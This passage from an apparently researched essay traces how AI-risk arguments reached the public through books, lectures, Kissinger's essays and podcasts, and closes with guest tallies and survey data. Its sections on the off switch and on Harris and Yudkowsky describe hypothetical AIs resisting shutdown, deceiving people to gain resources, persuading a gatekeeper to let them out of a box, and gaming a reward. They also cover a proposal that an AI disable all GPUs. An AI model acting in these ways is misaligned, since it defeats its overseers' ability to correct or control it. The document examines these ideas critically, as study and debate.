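The BBC then chose Russell to give its Reith Lectures, an annual series on Radio 4. He was the first computer scientist chosen, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), an announcement from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the research centre he founded at Berkeley. His four lectures included one on weapons, one on work and a final one on keeping control of machines. Leszkiewicz (2021) previewed the series for the *New Statesman* in *This year’s Reith Lectures ask*. She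 joked about "robot overlords", but the only danger she explained in any detail was social media. The World Socialist Movement, in *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, instead picked out his comparison of corporations to profit-maximising algorithms.

### How the off switch changed in the retelling

All these versions include a machine that will not let anyone switch it off. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom argued cautiously that an agent with a goal in the future can often do more to achieve it if the agent still exists. Even an agent that places no value on its own life would therefore care about surviving "to some degree", under "a fairly wide range of conditions".

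He then added that a program able to copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, so guarding the switch on a single computer might not stop it. The program has a stronger reason to protect its goal, because a future version with a different goal would stop working towards the present one.

Russell illustrated the argument with a robot that fetches coffee. In Scientific American he wrote that such a robot would have "a strong incentive" to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. The slides for his 2020 lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* reduce the reasoning to a few lines in a thought bubble, ending with a plan to disable the switch and "Taser all other Starbucks customers".

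On the next slide, the robot is unsure what people want, so it lets the human press the switch. Underneath, Russell wrote "Theorem: Robot is provably beneficial". The theorem comes from mathematical work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which assumes that the human is at least somewhat rational. Russell did list "non-rational humans" on a later slide as a topic for further research. But he left the condition out when he wrote that machines "will always defer to humans" however intelligent they become, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2022), a former IBM executive, quoted on his blog.

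Alexander's review changed the example again. In his version, an AI starts turning his dog into paperclips. When he shouts and lunges for the switch, the AI takes this as evidence that it has misunderstood him, so it stays still, "happy to be turned off".

Each retelling made the idea easier to remember. The coffee example is better than the paperclip one in one respect, because such a small errand shows that the problem does not depend on a grand ambition. Russell also offered a possible solution, which Bostrom's passage on survival had not. But the retellings turned "to some degree" into a near certainty, dropped the self-copying program, and gave the machine moods, even though Bostrom had opened his paper by warning against reading human feelings into machines.

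The solution has a gap that few general readers would have noticed. A machine defers because it is uncertain, and it becomes less uncertain as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, pointed out that once the machine has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to wait for permission, even if what it has learned is slightly wrong. Alexander directed his readers to this criticism and explained a related difficulty from Russell's book. Suppose a person values paperclips at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A robot that never considered that there might be two prices can't discover them, but one that considers every possibility, down to a separate price for each minute, can't learn anything general.

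### Christian, Ord and MacAskill

*The Alignment Problem* (2020), by the science writer Brian Christian, discussed the COMPAS software and the failures of face recognition alongside research on future systems, because in each case a machine had optimised what people measured instead of what they meant. In one example, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the boat circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets and catching fire, and scored more than human players usually did. Readers could watch a video of this. The example is better evidence that goals are hard to specify than that machines will resist changes to them, since the boat did not resist correction.

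In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10. His figures for nuclear war and climate change were about 1 in 1,000 each. He started from experts' rough view that machines had an even chance of outperforming people at almost everything within the century. If their arrival then led to catastrophe one time in five, the overall chance would be 1 in 10. These were his own judgements, and he warned that any of them could be wrong by a factor of three, which would put the AI figure anywhere from about 3 to 30 percent.

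Ord and William MacAskill had helped to start effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argued that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority, and that AI matters largely because it could make one set of values permanent. Software can copy itself and need not die, so a dictator with obedient machines could hold power for as long as a machine pursuing its own goals could. This version can persuade readers who find a machine rebellion far-fetched, but they have to accept more philosophy to agree with it. The collapse in November 2022 of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been effective altruism's most prominent donor, also damaged the movement's reputation.

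### Books about other worries

The same readers could buy books with little or nothing about superintelligence. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked in finance, wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) about secret, large-scale scoring systems that harm people. A well-regarded teacher in Washington lost her job because of one such system. Her score depended on how much her pupils' test results had improved, and she suspected that staff at their previous school had inflated the earlier results. She could not get anyone to explain the calculation. O'Neil wanted audits and rules, and readers could understand why without imagining any future technology.

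In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google in China, described AI development as a contest between China and the United States. He thought China's data and hard-driving entrepreneurs would matter more than American research, and that machines would be technically able to do 40 to 50 percent of American jobs within ten to twenty years. An official persuaded by his book would probably want to develop AI faster, whereas Bostrom's readers had reasons to slow down.

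For *Atlas of AI* (2021), Kate Crawford visited a lithium mine in Nevada and an Amazon warehouse. She argued that AI is an industry that extracts minerals, labour and data, and that talk of disembodied minds hides the people this extraction harms.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, published *The Coming Wave* in September 2023, two months before the British government's AI summit. He worried that cheap, powerful tools for AI and biology could spread to everyone, and that governments could become oppressive in trying to stop them. He also complained that in countless meetings where he tried to raise disinformation, privacy or autonomous weapons, he ended up answering questions about consciousness and the Singularity, the moment when machines improve themselves beyond human understanding. This is some evidence that the superintelligence argument had reached the people in those meetings,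 though he does not say they got it from books.

### Henry Kissinger

Kissinger, secretary of state under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, became interested in AI by accident in his nineties. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in *The Atlantic* in 2018, he recalled a conference on transatlantic affairs about three years earlier. He was about to skip the session on AI but stayed after hearing the opening. The speaker, evidently from DeepMind, described a program that had taught itself Go and would soon challenge the world's best players. Kissinger and his co-authors added in a later book that one of them had urged him to stay. He then organized private discussions with acquaintances in technology and the humanities, which made him more worried. He later became a source for the press.

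His essay had three main concerns: that AI would misread instructions because it lacks context, that it would change how people think, and that it would reach conclusions nobody could explain. The first is close to the alignment argument, and he thought it more likely than the machine revolts of science fiction. But he also wrote that AI "establishes its own objectives", although DeepMind's engineers had told the program to win at Go. Russell argued nearly the opposite, that a machine may do terrible things in pursuit of the objective people gave it.

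Specialists noticed the essay at once. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI shared it on its website on 1 June in a post titled *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018). That October, the philosopher Yuk Hui based a New York lecture on it, e-flux's *What Begins After the End of Enlightenment?* (2018), and asked whether the Enlightenment had really ended.

Kissinger's article also reached the White House. In May 2018 the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, sent President Trump a short memo asking for a national AI strategy. *The New York Times* reported that August that Mattis had quoted the article and proposed a presidential commission, so that America would lead in the "transformation of the human condition". Both the phrase and the proposal for a commission were Kissinger's. Such clear proof that a piece of writing influenced the wording of advice to a president is rare. But Kissinger had wanted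 eminent thinkers to relate AI to humanistic traditions, while Mattis was worried about falling behind China. The article also did not give Congress the idea for the AI commission it created that summer, because a member had already introduced the bill in March.

In February 2019 Kissinger discussed the essay at MIT with the columnist Thomas Friedman, while students protested nearby against his invitation. The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019) reported his view that the transparency essential to arms control would be hard to establish for AI. He developed the point in *The Age of AI* (2021), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of MIT's new computing college. Governments cannot count copies of a program the way they count missile silos from space, and they may not know what a rival's program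 can do until someone uses it.

Henry Kissinger's last major essay on AI, written with the political scientist Graham Allison, appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023, weeks before he died at 100. The two men urged America and China to begin talks on limiting the dangers of AI, and eventually to support an international agency like the one for nuclear energy. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met the following month, they agreed to government talks on AI. Officials had been preparing that meeting for some time, so the timing alone is poor evidence that the essay had any effect. Kissinger had also met Xi in Beijing that July and could have made the case in person.

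### Who read the books?

The best-documented readers were in technology. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford, advertised *Superintelligence* with praise from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson. Sam Altman recommended the book on his blog in early 2015 and helped to found OpenAI that December. Blurbs are selected to be favorable, but these people also praised the book in public. It is harder to show that the book influenced them. Musk called it "worth reading" in August 2014 and promised his $10 million five months later, but he had already warned about AI on American television that June, before the book came out. The book did not start his concern, though it may have strengthened it or given him better arguments.

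Evidence about politicians is thinner. *Barack Obama reveals favourite books of 2018* (O'Connor, 2018) includes *Life 3.0* among 29 titles. By then Obama had been out of office for nearly two years, and the list does not include his views on the book.

Boris Johnson came closer to using one of these books in office. Johnson (2021), in *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old and quoted Ord's remark that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". The comparison resembles one in *The Precipice*, though Johnson did not name the book, and a speechwriter may have found the line elsewhere. He used it to argue for cutting carbon emissions and mentioned AI only once, as a way to grow more food. He left out Ord's ranking of AI as a far greater danger than climate change.

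The UN Development Programme also published a short essay by Ord on existential risk in its 2020 *Human Development Report*. The essay's inclusion does not show how many governments read it.

Sales are a poor measure of influence on elites. *Superintelligence* came seventeenth on *The New York Times*'s list of bestselling science books for August 2014, a respectable result for an academic publisher but far from a mass readership. Buyers do not always finish a difficult book, and an official can pick up its argument from a review, an adviser or an interview with the author. There seems to be no survey of which of these books ministers or their staff had read, and no systematic count of how often official reports cited them.

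## What did long podcasts explain, and whom did they reach?

Between 2016 and 2023, Bostrom, Russell, Tegmark and Yudkowsky all explained their views on long-form podcasts, interview shows whose episodes usually run an hour or more with one guest. Listeners could learn what Bostrom thought without finishing *Superintelligence*. The best of these interviews explained the alignment argument step by step, which newspapers almost never did. Podcasts also drew people into effective altruism, and surveys of the movement give some idea of how many. There seems to be no comparable survey of politicians or officials.

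### What two hours allow

Two hours of conversation at an ordinary speaking pace comes to about 18,000 words, more than twenty times the length of an 800-word article. A reporter with 800 words can quote someone who is worried about AI and someone who isn't, but seldom has room for either to answer the other. The host of a long interview can raise an objection, hear the answer, say that it misses the point, and hear a second answer.

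Television, like the short article, leaves little room to explain a subject. Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist who used to guest-host cable news programmes, said in Semafor's *Mixed Signals* (2025) that it is very hard to do much in an interview of four to eight minutes. He had been frustrated that he could never give a whole programme to one subject.

The extra time in a long podcast matters for explaining AI alignment because the argument depends on several unfamiliar ideas, and a listener who hears only the conclusion is likely to think of a science fiction film. The listener has to know what the speaker means by intelligence, how a machine can have a goal without having feelings, and why machines with quite different goals might behave alike.

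Listeners also hear how a guest handles a difficult question. This mattered for Yudkowsky, who never went to high school and has no degree. MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), a full transcript of his conversation with the podcast host Sam Harris, records him admitting that he lost money betting against AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the human champion at Go. When Harris suggested that many sceptical researchers secretly believed only a biological brain could think, Yudkowsky objected that they would call this a straw man. A guest who admits mistakes and is fair to opponents sounds trustworthy, but a guest's manner is weak evidence about what machines will do.

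Podcasts also lack most of a newspaper's checks. The host hears many claims for the first time while recording and can't look them up. When there is only one guest, the host has to make the case for absent opponents. Most shows cut little, so the important points are mixed in with digressions. Harris and Yudkowsky, for example, spent nearly 15 minutes on why institutions get stuck, during which Yudkowsky described stringing up the equivalent of 100 light bulbs in his apartment to treat his wife's seasonal depression.

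### The main shows

Harris, a neuroscientist and popular author, met Yudkowsky at the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 and gave a TED talk about losing control of AI in 2016. On *Making Sense*, which he first called *Waking Up*, he interviewed Russell in November 2016, Tegmark in 2017 and Yudkowsky in February 2018. The EA Forum's *Sam Harris* page also lists Ord, MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, among his guests.

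Bostrom appeared on Sam Harris's podcast in March 2019, but AI was not the main subject. The show's description, reproduced in *Nick Bostrom on Sam Harris podcast*, lists nuclear deterrence, "turnkey totalitarianism" and whether the world is a computer simulation, but mentions AI only in Bostrom's biography. Harris sometimes had several guests at once. The historian of technology George Dyson and the psychologist Alison Gopnik joined Russell on Making Sense (2019), and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI methods, joined Russell on Making Sense (2023). By 2019 Harris reserved some full-length episodes for subscribers, so other listeners may have heard only part of the argument.

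The *80,000 Hours Podcast*, which began in mid-2017, went into much more technical detail. 80,000 Hours is a career-advice organisation within effective altruism. The podcast's host, Robert Wiblin, interviewed researchers few newspaper readers would have heard of. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later the head of Anthropic, was a guest in the summer of 2017. In 2018 Paul Christiano, also of OpenAI, talked about alignment for nearly four hours.

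Wiblin's audience was small at first. 80,000 Hours reported nearly 12,000 subscribers and about 10,300 downloads a week in October 2018, and none of its three most popular recent episodes was about AI. After eight years, the podcast had about 127,000 subscribers, according to 80,000 Hours' *Changes to the 80k podcast*. Wiblin sometimes asked the movement to suggest questions. EA Forum's *80,000 Hours podcast* shows him doing so in May 2022 for an interview with Tegmark on AI safety, and in June 2023 for one with Klein on AI policy. In the latter interview, Klein advised campaigners on political framing.

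Lex Fridman, a researcher at MIT, at first had an audience of engineers. He recorded his episode *Stuart Russell* partly for an MIT course on general AI. He soon widened his range of subjects, and *Sam Harris* covers free will, psychedelics and UFOs as well as AI. Within three weeks in the spring of 2023, his regular listeners heard interviews with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and with Yudkowsky and Tegmark, two of the people most alarmed by OpenAI's work.

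The comedian Joe Rogan had a far larger and more general audience. In September 2018 Elon Musk told him that he had met Obama solely to talk about AI, and had also warned Congress and the state governors. Sounding resigned, Musk said that nobody seemed to see where the technology was going. Most of the next day's coverage was about him smoking marijuana during the recording. Musk's account of the meeting fits Obama's remark to *Wired* that the two had spoken. If it is true, Obama heard the warning in person at least two years before Rogan's listeners did.

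Klein moved his interview show to *The New York Times* in January 2021. That June he spoke to Brian Christian about *The Alignment Problem* and to Altman about who would profit from AI. In 2023 he interviewed Marcus, and also Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the White House after leading work on protecting people from harmful automated decisions. Klein's listeners therefore heard about both present harms and existential risk, which was less common on the shows closer to effective altruism. His audience probably included more Washington officials than Rogan's did, though no published figures confirm this.

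The *Times* launched *Hard Fork* in October 2022 with the reporters Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. It is closer to a weekly news programme than a long interview. In February 2023 Roose described on the show how Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had said it loved him and told him to leave his wife.

Dwarkesh Patel, who started his show, Dwarkesh Podcast, as a student in 2020, prepared more technical questions than most hosts and argued with his guests. He described his April 2023 episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, as four hours in which he tried to think of reasons why AI might not kill everyone and Yudkowsky explained why he was wrong. For people in a hurry, Patel recommended a 69-minute section, still more than ten times as long as a typical television interview, in which they debated his main reasons for doubt.

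### Harris and Yudkowsky on the paperclip machine

Harris's interview with Yudkowsky shows how much a patient host could cover in one conversation. The Making Sense episode, *AI* (2018), came out on 6 February and lasted 127 minutes.

Harris and Yudkowsky spent about the first twenty minutes of the discussion on what intelligence is. Yudkowsky compared defining it to defining fire before anyone understood fire. A wise person would have pointed to the bright, hot stuff that comes out of wood and left the theories for later. For intelligence, he pointed to the fact that humans can go to the Moon and mice can't. Harris suggested that intelligence is the ability to meet goals flexibly in many environments. Yudkowsky made this more exact by imagining every possible outcome ranked from the one an agent likes least to the one it likes most. He said the agent is intelligent to the extent that it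 can push the future towards the top of that ranking.

This definition does not settle what belongs at the top. A listener who accepts it has already accepted part of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because the definition treats skill and goals as separate things. Yudkowsky added a qualification that popular accounts usually leave out. He thought that humans' values may well change as they become smarter, and claimed only that some possible minds are different.

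Yudkowsky also corrected the paperclip story. As far as he knew, he had invented it on a mailing list, and he thought people had since garbled it. In the popular version, someone puts an AI in charge of a paperclip factory and it takes over the universe. Yudkowsky said that nobody able to build such a machine would be foolish enough to give it that goal. In his original version, the builders fail to give the machine the goal they intended, and what it ends up valuing most happens to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. More careful instructions might prevent the factory disaster, but they would not help builders who cannot reliably make a machine adopt any instruction as its goal.

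Harris then raised two doubts from earlier guests on his show. The physicist David Deutsch expected AI to be an extension of humanity, like our descendants, and to inherit our values and improve on them. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had said that if a machine made too many paperclips, he would unplug it or shoot it.

Yudkowsky began with Deutsch, saying that nobody can settle what a machine will do by choosing a definition of intelligence. Harris thought Deutsch's doubt was more practical. He said Deutsch accepted that a dangerous machine was possible but thought people would have to be incredibly stupid to build one, and so probably wouldn't. Yudkowsky replied that he was making a claim about computer science and was not interested in which story people found most satisfying.

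He then argued that a paperclip machine could exist. He imagined a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would work out how to make enormous numbers of paperclips. They would also keep farming and doing science, because starving or ignorant people make fewer paperclips. A machine whose ultimate goal was making paperclips could reason the same way without anyone paying it. It would only have to keep working out which course of action leads to the most paperclips, which is a question of fact, and take it.

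This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a very intelligent machine could not have a pointless goal. But it does not address the doubt Harris had just described, because such a machine could be possible even if nobody would be stupid enough to build it.

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in the second hour. He expected builders to mean well but not know how to succeed. He argued that natural selection shaped human beings to spread their genes, yet people do not explicitly aim to do that and want hundreds of other things instead. Similarly, training a neural network hard enough on one task might produce a general intelligence that performs the task but has different goals. He thought that asking a machine for two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, already involved nearly all the difficulty. The machine would have to invent new biotechnology, and it could make success more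 certain by stopping anyone from shutting it down. The example avoids moral philosophy because nobody disagrees about what counts as two identical strawberries.

Yudkowsky said several times that he thought alignment was difficult, not that it was impossible. He feared that a careless version of a powerful AI would be ready two years before a safe one. Harris did not ask where the two-year figure came from. It was probably only an illustration, but the urgency of the argument depends on the length of that delay.

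Yudkowsky answered Tyson's objection by asking what Tyson would do if he were in the box, with someone less intelligent pointing a gun at him. Tyson would hardly start by making threats. To show that people are easier to persuade than they think, Yudkowsky described two games he had played over the internet, in which he played an AI locked in a box and another person played the gatekeeper. He promised to pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if he failed to talk his way out. Both gatekeepers let him out, and they had agreed never to reveal what he said.

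Harris asked for at least a general description. Yudkowsky answered that there was no special trick and that he "just did it the hard way". Harris didn't ask whether he had ever lost. Yudkowsky had written in a 2008 blog post that, after winning his first two games, he played three more for larger sums and lost the last two. His point may still hold, because a superintelligence could be far more persuasive than he is. But two wins out of two sounds much more impressive than three out of five, and nobody outside the games can examine what happened in any of them.

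Harris also raised the objection that the idea of a lying machine sounds like "pure anthropomorphism". Yudkowsky replied that deceiving people helps with many different goals, an example of instrumental convergence. A conman who only wants money doesn't have to enjoy lying. Similarly, a machine that has learned how people work may learn that they give more resources to a machine they believe is kind, even if none of its programmers meant to teach it deception.

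### The questions Harris didn't ask

The most drastic proposal came about two hours in. Yudkowsky said that the first general AI should do one narrow job, shutting down the race to build others by installing off switches in all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI developers rely on. This would give whoever controlled the machine power over every other laboratory and government. An official would want to know who could authorise this and how other countries would react, but Harris asked what Yudkowsky could say to listeners whom the argument had not yet moved.

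With no fact-checker, a podcast could present a doubtful anecdote as established fact. To argue that experts can misjudge how close a breakthrough is, Yudkowsky told Harris that two years before the physicist Enrico Fermi produced a nuclear chain reaction, Fermi had thought one was fifty years away, if it was possible at all. Yudkowsky had made the same claim in an essay the previous October, but admitted there that he hadn't kept the source. Harris hadn't read the essay, so listeners heard the claim without that caveat.

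Listeners heard opposing views mostly from Yudkowsky himself. The economist Robin Hanson had long argued against him that AI would improve gradually, because it would have to reproduce a great deal of work that human civilisation has already done. When Harris asked for the best version of Hanson's argument, Yudkowsky summarised it in one sentence. Harris interviewed Hanson the following month. Harris also mentioned to Yudkowsky the common view that the real danger is bad people using AI that works as intended. Yudkowsky said twice that people who held it were "just wrong", and Harris moved on. Neither man mentioned discrimination by existing software, although ProPublica had investigated COMPAS nearly two years earlier.

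Harris was well prepared, and the conversation got as far as it did because he knew the subject. But he and Yudkowsky already agreed about the main point, and he was better at helping Yudkowsky answer beginners' questions than at looking for weaknesses in the answers.

### The Bankless interview, February 2023

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, the hosts of the cryptocurrency show *Bankless*, had never made an episode about AI when they invited Yudkowsky on, about three months after ChatGPT's release. Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) came out on 20 February and lasted 98 minutes. It opens with a clip of Yudkowsky saying he thinks "the last winds" are starting to blow.

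Much of Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument on Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die* (2023) was the same as when he spoke to Sam Harris in 2018. He still thought that nobody knew how to make a powerful AI safe, so it made little difference whether the people who built it first were good or bad. But he had worried in 2018 that alignment would take too long, and by 2023 he had almost given up hope. Bankless' episode became the basis for an online sale of 100 digital collectibles, with a tenth of the proceeds promised to MIRI. The sale's description summed up his view as "we're already too late", and according to it, the conversation sent the hosts "into an existential crisis".

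Adams and Hoffman could react as most of their listeners would, which Harris could not, but they were less able to test what they heard. A follow-up session, published as *Transcript*, took up some questions the interview had left unclear, such as why people can't simply ask AI systems to help solve alignment. Hanson then argued the opposing case in a separate Bankless episode, *We're Not Going to Die*, and criticised Yudkowsky's assumptions one by one. Anyone who heard only the first episode would have missed both the follow-up and Hanson's criticism.

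Some podcasts let opponents answer each other directly. In 2020, for example, the Future of Life Institute recorded a conversation between Steven Pinker and Russell.

Bankless (2023) had 294,537 views on YouTube, according to an undated count. That figure leaves out people who listened on other apps and includes people who stopped after a few minutes.

### How many people did podcasts recruit?

The best evidence about audiences comes from effective altruism's surveys of its own members. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* asked people where they had first heard of the movement, and 1,912 answered. Of those who got involved in 2020, 15.2 percent had first heard of it on a podcast, compared with 17.1 percent through a personal contact and 16.5 percent through 80,000 Hours. Harris's show accounted for 59 percent of the answers that identified a podcast. If the people who gave details were typical,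 it introduced about 9 percent of that year's newcomers.

AI probably didn't attract most of them. Harris's most successful recruiting episodes were two conversations with MacAskill, in 2016 and 2020. The second, *Doing Good*, was about charity, wealth and choosing causes to support. *The most successful EA podcast of all time* reports an estimate that more than 600 people promised to give part of their income to effective charities partly because of the two episodes. The estimate involves some guesswork. About 800 people had told the organisation that runs the pledge that a podcast helped them find it, but only 123 said which one. Since 107 of those named Harris, the organisation assumed a similar share among the rest. The team behind an earlier survey noticed nobody who named the Yudkowsky episode in the written answers.

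Harris also took the pledge himself and recommended it on a show that carried no advertising. Tim Ferriss, who has a larger audience and recommends many things, had also interviewed MacAskill, but *The most successful EA podcast of all time* attributes only eight referrals to his show, though the pledge form did not ask about sources until more than a year after that episode. In a comment on Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, the pledge organisation attributed much of the jump in 2020 to Harris's pledge and said that its staff had done "a lot of work behind the scenes". Recording these recruits under "podcast" in a survey therefore credits the show with some of the staff's work.

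A different survey from the same year makes podcasts look almost irrelevant. Open Philanthropy, a foundation and major funder of effective altruism, asked people working on the long-term future, or interested in doing so, how they had first met the movement's ideas. Only about 2 percent mentioned a podcast. The gap shrinks when the comparison is between similar people:

| Group | First heard through a podcast |
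|---|---|
| EA Survey, people who got involved in 2020 | 15.2% |
| EA Survey, all respondents | about 7% |
| EA Survey, people who got involved before 2017 | 3% |
| Open Philanthropy's survey | about 2% |

Timing explains most of the difference. Half of Open Philanthropy's respondents had met the ideas by about 2015, before the *80,000 Hours Podcast* existed and before Harris first interviewed MacAskill. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was by invitation, and that the foundation and its advisers mostly chose people they already knew and thought particularly promising. Few of them were newcomers. The survey had 217 respondents, so 2 percent is only four or five people, too few to distinguish reliably from the 3 percent in the EA Survey's older group.

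The 15.2 percent may also exaggerate the lasting effect of podcasts, because people drift away from the movement and those who joined in 2020 had little time to leave before the survey. But asking only about first contact doesn't measure how podcasts affect people who are already interested. Elsewhere in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 20.6 percent named the *80,000 Hours Podcast* as one of the largest influences on their ability to do good, close to the 21.5 percent who named books about effective altruism.

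Both surveys measure recruitment to a movement, not the views of officials. A civil servant who heard Yudkowsky on a podcast and then raised AI at work, but never called herself an effective altruist, would not appear in either. Rose also warns that the foundation's survey records mainly success stories, so it provides little evidence about listeners whom the ideas put off.

When a reader asked, Sleegers and Moss looked up the survey respondents who said in 2022 that they had come in through Harris's show. About 87 percent were men, 86 percent were white, and their average age was about 31. They were closer in age to a minister's researchers than to most ministers, but the survey doesn't show how many worked in government.

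### Podcasts instead of books

While promoting his own book in 2025, Klein came to think that podcasts sold fewer copies than television did. He suspected that podcasts substitute for books, because after several hours with an author, a listener may feel that they understand the argument and don't need to read another 300 pages. This may help explain how these ideas spread. Klein wasn't sure that podcasts sold fewer copies, because sales after a television appearance come all at once, while podcasts may sell books over a longer period.

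If Klein is right, more people encountered the alignment argument than book sales suggest, and an adviser could know Bostrom's or Russell's case fairly well without reading either author. But the adviser would know the spoken version, which has no footnotes and fewer qualifications.

Klein also pointed out that most people do something else while they listen, such as folding laundry. He thought listeners gave his own 90-minute interviews closer attention than anything else he produced, but he compared Rogan's show to old drive-time radio, which people tune in and out of. People who listen that way can follow a story about Musk more easily than an argument that starts with a definition. Someone who missed Yudkowsky's first twenty minutes might well remember his paperclip example but still think it was about a paperclip factory.

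## Who was invited to speak, who was left out, and who paid?

Sam Harris and Lex Fridman, who hosted two of the main podcasts on AI risk, often interviewed people who feared losing control of AI and people who ran the companies building it. They seldom interviewed people who had documented harms AI was already causing, and they almost never interviewed government officials. Foundations paid for some of the journalism about AI risk, but Harris relied on subscribers and Fridman on advertisers.

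### A tally of guests

Karpathy's *Lexicap* lists and transcribes nearly all of Fridman's first 325 episodes, the last of which came out in autumn 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. This rough count includes guests from episodes whose titles mention AI, algorithms, machine learning, robots, superintelligence or a company that develops AI. The guest must also have either taken a public position on AI's dangers or founded or run OpenAI, DeepMind, Google or Meta. Repeat guests are counted once.

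The second column applies the same rule to Harris's show from 2016 to 2023, using episode descriptions as well as titles. Some descriptions are only one sentence long, so the figures for his show are minimums.

| Group | Fridman, 2018 to autumn 2022 | Harris, 2016 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and heads of AI companies | 7: Brockman, Hassabis, Musk, Schmidt, Sutskever, Zaremba, Zuckerberg | 2: Schmidt, Suleyman |
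| Alignment researchers and others who warned of losing control | 7: Boeree, Bostrom, Dragan, Harris, Russell, Tegmark, Urban | 4: Bostrom, Russell, Tegmark, Yudkowsky |
| Critics concerned with present harms | 4: Howard, Isbell, Kearns, Lanier | 1: Marcus |
| Sceptics of existential risk | 6: Brooks, Chollet, LeCun, Melanie Mitchell, Ng, Pinker | 3: Andreessen, Gopnik, Hawkins |
| Serving officials | 0 | 0 |

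The sorting involves some judgement. Kai-Fu Lee could count as a critic because he predicted heavy job losses, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil could count as a sceptic. Marcus is counted only for Harris's show, because when he first spoke to Fridman, in 2019, he was mainly arguing about how to build AI. Changes like these would move a total by one or two.

Before ChatGPT, Fridman invited almost as many sceptics as worriers. Mitchell, a sceptical computer scientist, had responded in *The New York Times* to Russell's warnings two months before her interview. But the worriers sometimes got more time. The interview with Pinker, another sceptic, lasted 38 minutes in October 2018, while Tegmark's and Russell's that year each lasted more than 80, according to the episode list *Lex Fridman Podcast*.

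Four critics of AI's present harms appeared on Fridman's show, including Michael Kearns, who studies fairness in algorithms, and the roboticist Ayanna Howard. Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Cathy O'Neil and Kate Crawford are not on Karpathy's list. Only four of the 24 people in Fridman's column are women.

Episode titles became more alarming after ChatGPT. Tegmark's first appearance, in 2018, was named after his book. His April 2023 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark* (2023), was subtitled "The Case for Halting AI Development", and the title of Yudkowsky's interview two weeks earlier included the phrase "the End of Human Civilization".

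By the summer of 2023, Fridman was asking most of his guests about AI. The Lex Fridman Podcast website gives timed outlines for ten consecutive episodes from that June and July. Eight have a chapter on AI or ChatGPT, including the interview with the actor Matthew McConaughey. Five have a chapter on AI's dangers or safety, totaling about 80 minutes. Fridman spent 55 of those minutes with the investor Marc Andreessen and the programmer George Hotz, who both opposed slowing AI down. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had 14 minutes, Zuckerberg six and the software engineer Chris Lattner four. None of the five worked on alignment or was known for documenting AI's present harms. The only serving official among the ten guests, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, talked about AI for ten minutes.

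The *80,000 Hours Podcast* did not aim for a balance of opinion in the same way. In September 2023 it released a collection of ten of its key episodes on AI, which it openly presented as showing how the subject looks from "a broadly longtermist, existential risk, or effective altruism flavoured point of view" (80,000 Hours, 2023). Longtermists think that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority.

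*AI Talk as a Fraction of Podcast Discourse* (Dollman, 2025), an unfinished student project, offers a partial check on how much these audiences heard about AI. It measured the share of AI talk in the complete runs of four shows. That share grew on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. Dollman found so few AI episodes on Ezra Klein's show that he plotted the raw number instead of a percentage. The small number surprised him because Klein takes the subject very seriously. Dollman had not yet separated talk about safety from talk about business, so his work cannot confirm the tally of guests, but it suggests that a few memorable interviews can make a show seem more concerned with AI than it is.

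### Opinion pages in Sweden

The opinion pages of Swedish newspapers had a different mix of writers. Bruinsma and colleagues found 318 articles mentioning AI published there between 2000 and October 2023, and judged that 74 were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of the 74, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and company employees wrote the other four together.

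The researchers then sorted the articles by the kind of risk their argument centred on. Thirty-one were about short-term risks, such as police using unreliable face recognition, and only 11 were about long-term or existential ones. Academics wrote eight of those 11, and politicians wrote none. Most of the politicians made no argument about risk.

The academics who warned of long-term risk came mostly from mathematics, economics and philosophy, and seldom from computer science. One mathematician wrote four of the articles. The computer scientists wrote about short-term risks or did not discuss risk. A reader in Stockholm would therefore have seen roughly the reverse of the podcasts' mix, with much more coverage of present harms than of existential risk, and company founders far less prominent.

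Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics, not politicians, were steering the Swedish debate. Their numbers support this for opinion pages, but the sample is small, and only one coder read each article, so disagreements between coders would have gone unnoticed. Newspapers also choose partly from what people send in, so a count of published pieces can't show whether Swedish politicians had little to say about superintelligence or editors turned their articles down.

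### How guests got onto the shows

Hosts first invited people they already wanted to talk to. Fridman and Harris were both interested in AI before they interviewed most of the guests in the table.

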